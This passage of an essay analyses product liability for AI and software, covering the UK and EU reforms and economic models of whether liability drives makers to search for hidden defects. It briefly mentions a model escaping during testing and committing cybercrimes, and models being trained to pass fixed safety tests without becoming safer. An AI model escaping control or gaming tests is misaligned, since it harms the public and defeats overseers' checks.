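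The proposals resemble the directive in many respects, but the treatment of difficult evidence differs.

| Issue | Consumer Protection Act 1987 | EU directive | Law Commission's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software supplied online | Doubtful | A product | A product |
| Proof of defect | Claimant must prove it | Presumed in several situations | Rebuttable presumption, and risk sharing in exceptionally difficult cases |
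| Development risk defence | Yes | Yes, with national opt-outs | Keep, with any updates needed for digital products |
| Property used for both work and private life | Covered only if mainly private | Covered | Covered |
| Lost or corrupted data | Not listed | Covered unless used for work | Covered |
| Time limit after supply | 10 years | 10 years, or 25 for latent injury | 10 years, or 25 for latent harm |
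| New time limit after substantial modification | No | Yes | Yes, if the producer made the modification |

One form of risk-sharing mechanism could pay each claimant in proportion to the chance that a defect caused the harm. Suppose 100 people each suffer £1m of harm, and the evidence in each case indicates a 40% chance that a software defect caused it. English courts normally require a claimant to show that her case is more likely true than not, so all 100 would lose and *s* would be zero. If each received 40% of her loss, the maker would pay £40m. This equals the expected harm from the defect, so *s* would be about 1, but the money would be split equally among all 100 people, including about 60 whom the defect had not harmed.

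The details of the retained defences may matter as much as the new definition of a product. Under the 1987 Act, the development risk defence depends on what a producer of similar products might be expected to discover, which is arguably more generous to makers than a test based on the most advanced accessible knowledge. In 1997 the European Court declined to find the British wording unlawful, partly because no British court had yet interpreted it too generously. Now that Britain has left the EU, its courts may be freer to read that wording in makers' favour. The defence that a defect did not exist at the time of supply also needs rewriting so that it does not protect makers from claims over their own updates.

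Responses are due by 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. The government expects Britain's new regime for self-driving vehicles to begin at about the same time. Parliament would still have to legislate on the recommendations, so motor insurers may have to bring their first recovery claims under the present law.

A separate consultation may deal with some of the financial losses that product liability excludes. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reported that the British government, in its budget of 28 October 2026, promised to consult in 2027 on where liability for cyber breaches should lie. The hack of Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy an estimated £1.9bn. The government has not decided whether any new liability would involve private claims, legal duties on vendors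 or both.

### Objections from business and replies from claimants

Because the British consultation is still open, the main published arguments predate the October proposals. The law firm Freshfields says in *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project* that it warned the Law Commission against "overly dramatic, pro-claimant reforms", which it argued would burden businesses and make Britain less attractive for investment and innovation.

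The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members represent injured people, takes the opposite view. Responding to a separate consultation on product safety, APIL wrote that the present balance is "too favourable for businesses and manufacturers". It also opposed any presumption that a product is safe, because it had seen how such presumptions affect litigation. Both sides have a commercial interest, since law firms earn fees from defending and bringing these claims.

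Both reforms keep the development risk defence, which weakens the objection about innovation for undiscoverable faults. The objection has more force against the presumptions. If a model is too complex for a claimant to show that it was defective, its maker may find it just as hard to show that it was not, and could then pay for an injury that its product did not cause. Claimants can answer that under the present rules people injured by defective software can receive nothing, and that the maker chose how complex to make the model and which records to keep.

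## Does liability make manufacturers look for hidden defects? Arguments and evidence

The European directive and the British proposals would make manufacturers pay for more of the harm caused by defects in their products. This uncovers latent defects only if manufacturers that expect to pay more also search harder for defects. Economic theory gives good reasons to expect this, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold for latent defects. The evidence comes mostly from chemicals, medical implants and motor insurance, so only some of it applies to AI.

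### Why it might not matter who pays first

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient outcome whichever of them the law makes liable. In the opening search model, a £2m search had a 5% chance of finding a defect that would otherwise cause £100m of harm, and the repair cost £10m. Suppose everyone at risk is a customer, and the contracts free the maker from all liability. The search lowers the customers' combined expected losses by £5m, so they would pay up to £5m more in total for a product that had been searched. The search and any repair cost the maker £2.5m on average. If it raises its prices by £4m in total, both sides gain, so the maker searches even though its share *s* is zero.

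Insurers can put similar pressure on a maker. In *On Liability and Insurance*, Shavell (1982) compared insurers that can observe their policyholders' behaviour with insurers that can't. An insurer that can observe it will charge careful companies less, which gives companies a reason to take care even though the insurer pays the damages. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers in some fields are better than governments at gathering the information needed to set safety standards. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that regulators are not paid for performance, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. An insurer that has paid a claim can also sue the maker.

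On this view, a long chain of payers only slightly weakens the manufacturer's incentive to look for defects, because the motor insurer, the hospital and the retailer each pass their expected losses back by paying less for the product.

### Faults that nobody can price

The bargain fails if customers can't tell whether the maker searched. They pay the same price either way, so a maker that searches gets nothing back for its £2.5m. A promise to test thoroughly doesn't help much, because a maker that skips the tests can promise the same thing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews economic models in which the less buyers can observe about a product's safety, the further the maker's care tends to fall below the efficient level.

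Insurers know more than most buyers, but they learn largely from past claims. Waymo's school-bus fault caused no collisions, so an insurer that looked only at claims would have charged Waymo the same premium before and after the update that caused it.

Bystanders cannot bargain with the manufacturer. The pedestrian in the low-sun crash bought nothing from the carmaker, so she had no price to negotiate. Market pressure protects customers better than it protects bystanders, so liability matters most when the victim is not a customer.

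Competition can further weaken a company's incentive to look for hidden defects. Safety research is largely a fixed cost that a company pays before it sells anything, and rivals can often copy the results. If five companies share a market that once had a single seller, each has fewer sales over which to spread that cost. AI developers competing for customers face the same problem.

### Losses that never reach the maker

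Even without a contractual cap, the share of a loss that reaches the maker can shrink at every step. Suppose a defect causes £100m of harm and the victims collect £80m from deployers' insurers. The insurers seek half of that from the maker and win half of what they seek. The maker pays £20m, so *s* is 0.2. No single step cut the amount by more than half, but at that share the maker expects to gain only £0.5m from a £2m search.

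A maker may also be too poor to pay for the harm it causes, which economists call being judgment-proof. If a court orders a company with £20m in assets to pay £70m, the company loses only £20m. If it expects this, the other £50m gives it no reason to search for defects. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, see this danger in AI legal advice. A small start-up can advise thousands of people at little cost, and one systematic error could harm far more of them than the company could compensate.

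A supplier's defect can impose costs on the companies that buy its parts, as happened with Takata, a Japanese car-parts supplier. Takata made airbag inflators with a propellant that broke down after years of heat and humidity. Some exploded and sprayed metal into the car, killing at least 28 people in the United States. Carmakers had to recall about 67 million inflators there. In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to fraud and pay $1bn, of which $850m was for carmakers, and it filed for bankruptcy that June. If the recalls cost the carmakers $10bn, the $850m would cover 8.5% of that cost.

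Takata had given carmakers false test data for years, so the defect was hidden from them but not from Takata. The case is therefore better evidence about insolvency than about whether liability makes manufacturers look for defects. Because the carmakers were solvent, drivers still got free repairs and had someone to sue. The case also gave carmakers a reason to test their suppliers' parts. A retailer that depends on another company's AI model has the same reason to test it but is less able to, because it cannot inspect the model the way a carmaker can cut open an airbag inflator.

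### When knowledge is a liability

A search for defects may find a problem that is unclear or never fully repaired. For example, a tester may write that a car sometimes fails to detect pedestrians at dusk, and a manager may write that the problem is minor. A jury may read both notes in a lawsuit two years later.

If the maker in the opening model has a share of 0.6, its expected gain from searching is £2.5m. The search costs £2m, so the maker searches. The result changes if there is also a 5% chance that the search documents a fault the maker leaves unfixed and that a court awards £20m in punitive damages as a result. This risk costs £1m on average, which reduces the expected gain to £1.5m, so the maker no longer searches. Its share would have to be 0.7 for it to break even.

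Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American courts had given chemical makers an incentive not to study the dangers of their products. Someone who sues over a cancer that developed decades after exposure to a chemical must produce research showing that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research. If it does none, probably nobody else will, and the claim fails, whereas research that finds a danger becomes the plaintiff's best evidence.

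Some states protect a company whose testing met the state of the art, but Wagner considers this protection unreliable. Plaintiffs can often sue in a state without it, and a jury may decide that a good testing programme fell slightly short. She reports that more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research available. Her later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), adds that many companies have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the research on their products.

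Wagner limits her argument to harms that appear late and could have several causes. When a product causes harm at once, as when a car hits a pedestrian or an update crashes a computer, the victim can usually prove the cause without the maker's research. Mammogram software that misses a tumour and a chatbot that gradually worsens a user's illness are more like the chemicals, so their makers have more to gain from not looking for defects.

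Insurance can give manufacturers another reason not to look for defects. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous enough to cost its maker £30m in expected liability, and that it is otherwise harmless. An insurer that knows only this charges £3m. If the maker investigates and the insurer learns the result, the premium becomes either £30m or nothing. The average premium is still £3m, but a cautious company may prefer to pay that amount for certain. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, call this uncertainty about the premium classification risk. They show that it can outweigh the benefit of knowing how much care to take, in which case a maker would refuse the information even if it were free.

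The result depends on the company being risk-averse. A large company such as Google could absorb a £30m premium, so the argument applies better to a start-up. Annual renewals also weaken the argument, because an insurer can raise the premium once claims arrive.

Liability may also discourage makers from acting on what they learn after release. At first, usually only the company knows of the warning signs, and a recall alerts everyone the product may have hurt. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, shows that as the liability that follows a recall grows more severe, makers leave dangerous products on sale for longer and have less reason to study those already in use. Spier, a Harvard law professor, finds that under strict liability, makers that can buy back dangerous products offer too little and do so too seldom. In her model, a duty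 to warn customers after the sale produces the best outcome.

Software makers can often send out an update instead of paying to buy products back. Where no rule like the European directive's protects them, they may still worry that the update will be used as evidence that the old version was defective.

### Liability for what a maker should have known

Courts can remove the advantage of ignorance by treating a maker as if it had known whatever a reasonable search would have revealed. In the example, suppose a court would also award £20m against a maker that skipped a reasonable search that would have found the defect. The chance that a defect exists and that the search would find it is 5%, so skipping the search now costs the maker £1m on average. This cancels the £1m penalty for knowing, and a maker with a share of 0.6 searches again.

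Strict liability should give manufacturers a reason to look for hidden defects, because they pay whether or not they knew about them. Shavell concluded in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) that strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information about risk. Under negligence, the result depends on factors such as whether the court considers only how carefully the company acted or also whether it informed itself first.

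Wagner objects that Shavell assumed plaintiffs could get the evidence from somewhere other than the manufacturer. If *s* is always 1, the manufacturer's calculation in the search model is the same as society's, as Shavell's result implies. But if victims can prove their claims only with the manufacturer's own research, *s* depends on whether the manufacturer did any, and Shavell's result no longer follows. The dispute is therefore about how easily victims can prove a defect, which will differ between a car crash and a missed cancer.

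This also affects the proposal to pay each claimant in proportion to the chance that a defect caused the harm, which is one possible form of the Law Commission's risk sharing. Nobody can estimate that chance without test results, and Wagner warns that such a rule could increase the incentive not to test, because a company with no results may be the only one sure to avoid paying. The directive's presumptions suit this problem better because they can make missing evidence count against the maker.

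Some courts judge a design by information that emerged only after the sale, not just by what the maker should have known, as they did with asbestos. Ben-Shahar's *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* examines the incentives this creates. In the search model, liability for a fault that no existing test could find does not affect whether the maker runs the existing tests, because it costs the maker the same either way. Such liability can give the maker a reason to develop better tests, but the development risk defence removes that reason.

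A more radical approach, proposed in Lin's *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (2010), would treat failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, which a court could order the company to end before anyone is injured. Someone would then have to decide which tests were enough, which regulators struggle to do. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) gives the example of US rules that required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long the brake cables lasted. A fixed list of tests would be a particular problem for AI, because developers could train a model to pass those tests without making it safer in other situations.

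### What researchers have measured

Hylton (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, writes that theory can only offer predictions and that reliable conclusions require empirical work. But researchers have rarely measured how hard companies look for defects. They have mostly measured patents, research spending, injuries or deaths.

Wagner's figures on chemicals come closest to answering this question. By the early 1980s, enough information existed for at least a partial assessment of the health hazards of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which makers had to test by law, compared with about 10% of unregulated chemicals in commerce. Makers might have tested drugs and pesticides more anyway, because these are meant to affect living things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that legal testing requirements work and that the threat of liability alone did little. This evidence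 applies fairly well to AI systems whose harm is hard to trace. AI is often quicker to test, though, since developers can run many software tests in days, while a government animal study took six to eight years.

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared research spending and new products at American manufacturers with different expected liability costs. At the average level of liability, these costs raised the ratio of product research spending to sales by about 15%. The effect was positive at low and moderate levels of liability and negative at very high ones. The study supports the idea that a company facing liability invests in better designs. But product research includes work on speed, price and appearance as well as safety, so the 15% does not measure extra searching for hidden defects. Moderate liability may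 well encourage research at AI companies too, though the level at which it begins to discourage research could be quite different for software.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) traced the effect of liability along the supply chain for medical implants. After lawsuits over jaw and breast implants around 1990, implant makers became insolvent, and patients sued the large companies that had supplied the plastics and silicone. Several suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Implant patents then fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patents on polymers showed no significant change. Congress later protected most suppliers from such suits.

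The polymer suppliers resemble the makers of general AI models. Each supplier earned little from any one implant but risked a large claim, just as a model's maker earns $50,000 from the pool retailer and might face a $5m injury claim. The model's maker could respond by refusing risky customers instead of testing more. The comparison is limited, though, because the suppliers had not designed the implants and could have done little to make them safer, while an AI company can retrain its model.

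In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied whether insurance made drivers less careful, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They used changes in compulsory insurance laws to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states. They found that more insurance led to more traffic deaths. No-fault laws, which limited the right to sue the driver responsible, raised deaths by an estimated 6% or more.

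This is good evidence that reducing liability can lead to more deaths, but it concerns private motorists, who rarely calculate the cost of an accident. A company can employ people to do that. The American laws also differ from Britain's 2018 Act, which lets the insurer recover its payout from whoever was liable. The American result would apply more directly if British insurers seldom used that right.

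Polinsky and Shavell (2010), the most prominent sceptics, accept that liability can improve safety but doubt that the improvement is worth the cost. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, they argue that buyers avoid products with a bad record and that regulators already require many precautions, so lawsuits may add little to the safety of widely sold products. They cite studies of private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that found no clear safety benefit from liability. They also estimate that the system spends about a dollar on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

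Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that product liability gives injured people a right to redress from the company that injured them, and that a cost-benefit calculation leaves this right out. They also doubt that markets and regulators protect consumers as well as the sceptics suppose. Polinsky and Shavell answer that their critics exaggerated the proposal by describing it as ending all liability for widely sold products.

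The sceptics' argument is weaker for latent defects in AI, because buyers cannot avoid a fault they have not heard of and most AI software reaches the market without a regulator's approval. The argument is stronger for self-driving cars. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways over a fault that had hurt nobody, so liability could add little pressure to fix it. The sceptics' point about legal costs applies fully to AI, since proving a fault in a complex model requires expensive experts. Even a perfect liability system would leave some faults in place, because beyond some point another test costs more than the harm it prevents. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* makes the same point about products in general.

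### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers have improved safety in some industries. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address electrical hazards, and American motor insurers pay for the IIHS's crash tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also cites the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled data from medical malpractice claims to develop best practices that helped cause a sharp fall in deaths. In each case, insurers jointly paid for safety research that no single company had enough reason to fund.

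Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers mostly limit the extra carelessness that insurance creates, and seldom make a company safer than it would be without insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarises critics' examples of insurers that have charged too little to win customers, failed to cooperate with each other, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information.

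Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent for AI, because it also covers software that changes quickly. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022). After a break-in, the victim's lawyers often hire the technical investigators so that the findings stay confidential in any lawsuit. Some lawyers tell the investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements, and limit who inside the company may see the findings. Insurers often recommend these lawyers. This reduces the company's liability, but its own engineers may never learn how the attackers got in, and neither the insurer nor other companies can learn from the attack.

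AI companies would have the same motive to keep an investigation secret. CrowdStrike did publish its root-cause analysis, but Delta can now use it in its lawsuit against the company.

Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and works for an AI insurance company, expects insurers to have limited influence over ordinary product accidents, where market pressure already does much to encourage safety. He thinks they could have more influence over rare disasters that harm outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Developers may ignore losses larger than their assets and be too optimistic about events they have never experienced. A specialised insurer could correct some of this.

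Amir and colleagues are more hopeful about everyday errors. They propose that providers of AI legal advice carry insurance with premiums based on measured accuracy. That could work for mistakes an insurer can count, such as invented court cases, but it would miss a latent defect until somebody thought to measure it. None of these proposals for AI has a claims record yet, so the evidence from cyber insurance deserves more weight.

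### Four remedies in the search model

The proposed remedies change different parts of the maker's calculation. Suppose a maker has a share of 0.4 and also faces the £1m expected cost of creating evidence against itself. Suppose too that mandatory incident reporting would raise its share to 0.55 by helping victims and insurers connect their claims, and that uncapped liability for serious harm would raise it to 0.7.

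| Remedy | Maker's share *s* | Expected cost of knowing | Net gain from the £2m search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | £1m | −£1.5m |
| Mandatory incident reporting | 0.55 | £1m | −£0.75m |
| Protection for good-faith testing | 0.4 | £0 | −£0.5m |
| Uncapped liability for serious harm | 0.7 | £1m | £0 |
| Reporting and protection | 0.55 | £0 | +£0.25m |
| Uncapped liability and protection | 0.7 | £0 | +£1.0m |

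With these figures, no remedy makes the search clearly worthwhile on its own, but either pair that includes protection for testing does.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that the US government require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, and that it set up a voluntary, anonymised database for other incidents. Polinsky and Shavell's work on disclosure suggests that a duty to disclose can lead companies to investigate less. If companies can stay silent about bad results, customers can't tell a company that found a danger from one that never looked, so a company risks less by looking. A duty to disclose removes that protection. Under strict liability the duty makes no difference in their model, because customers receive full compensation and don't need to know the risk. Real victims often receive much less, so the duty would still discourage some investigation.

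A duty to report accidents should discourage testing less than a duty to report test results, since accidents happen whether or not the company tests. But a company can fail to notice accidents, as Tesla may have done because of gaps in its data. A reporting rule therefore also needs to specify what companies must record.

American aviation offers a model for protecting companies that test in good faith. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's safety database can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a company's test records to claim punitive damages. The protection would have to end if the company found a serious fault and didn't fix it, or the company would lose a reason to make repairs. Regulators and insurers should still have access to the records, because the secrecy in cyber insurance protects companies without helping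 anyone else find the fault.

Compulsory insurance matters most for manufacturers that cannot pay their full liability. If a company with £20m in assets faces a £70m liability, a search that finds the defect saves it £20m and costs it £10m in repairs. Its expected gain from searching is £0.5m, which is less than the search costs, so it does not search. If the company must insure the full £70m, an insurer that can verify the search and any repair should reduce the premium by £3.5m. That leaves the company £3m after expected repair costs, which makes the search worthwhile. An insurer that cannot verify them charges the same premium whether or not the company searches, so the company has even less reason to search than it did without insurance.

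Trout reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that companies unable to pay for pollution take less care, and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. However, inspectors can see a leaking oil well more easily than a fault in an AI model. For AI, Trout prefers a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes and bars developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

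Uncapped liability for serious harm would have the largest effect on a solvent maker with a low contractual cap. In the pool accident, it could raise the maker's share from 0.01 to 0.5 even if the customer sued only the retailer. It would have no effect on a maker that had already spent all its assets on other claims. It could also lead model makers to abandon risky customers, as the polymer suppliers did, or to delay a fix that might attract lawsuits. A very high cap, set at an amount that insurers would cover, would make them less likely to abandon those customers. The maker might then charge the pool retailer more than a bookshop for the same model, and the retailer could at least learn from the higher price that its use was dangerous.
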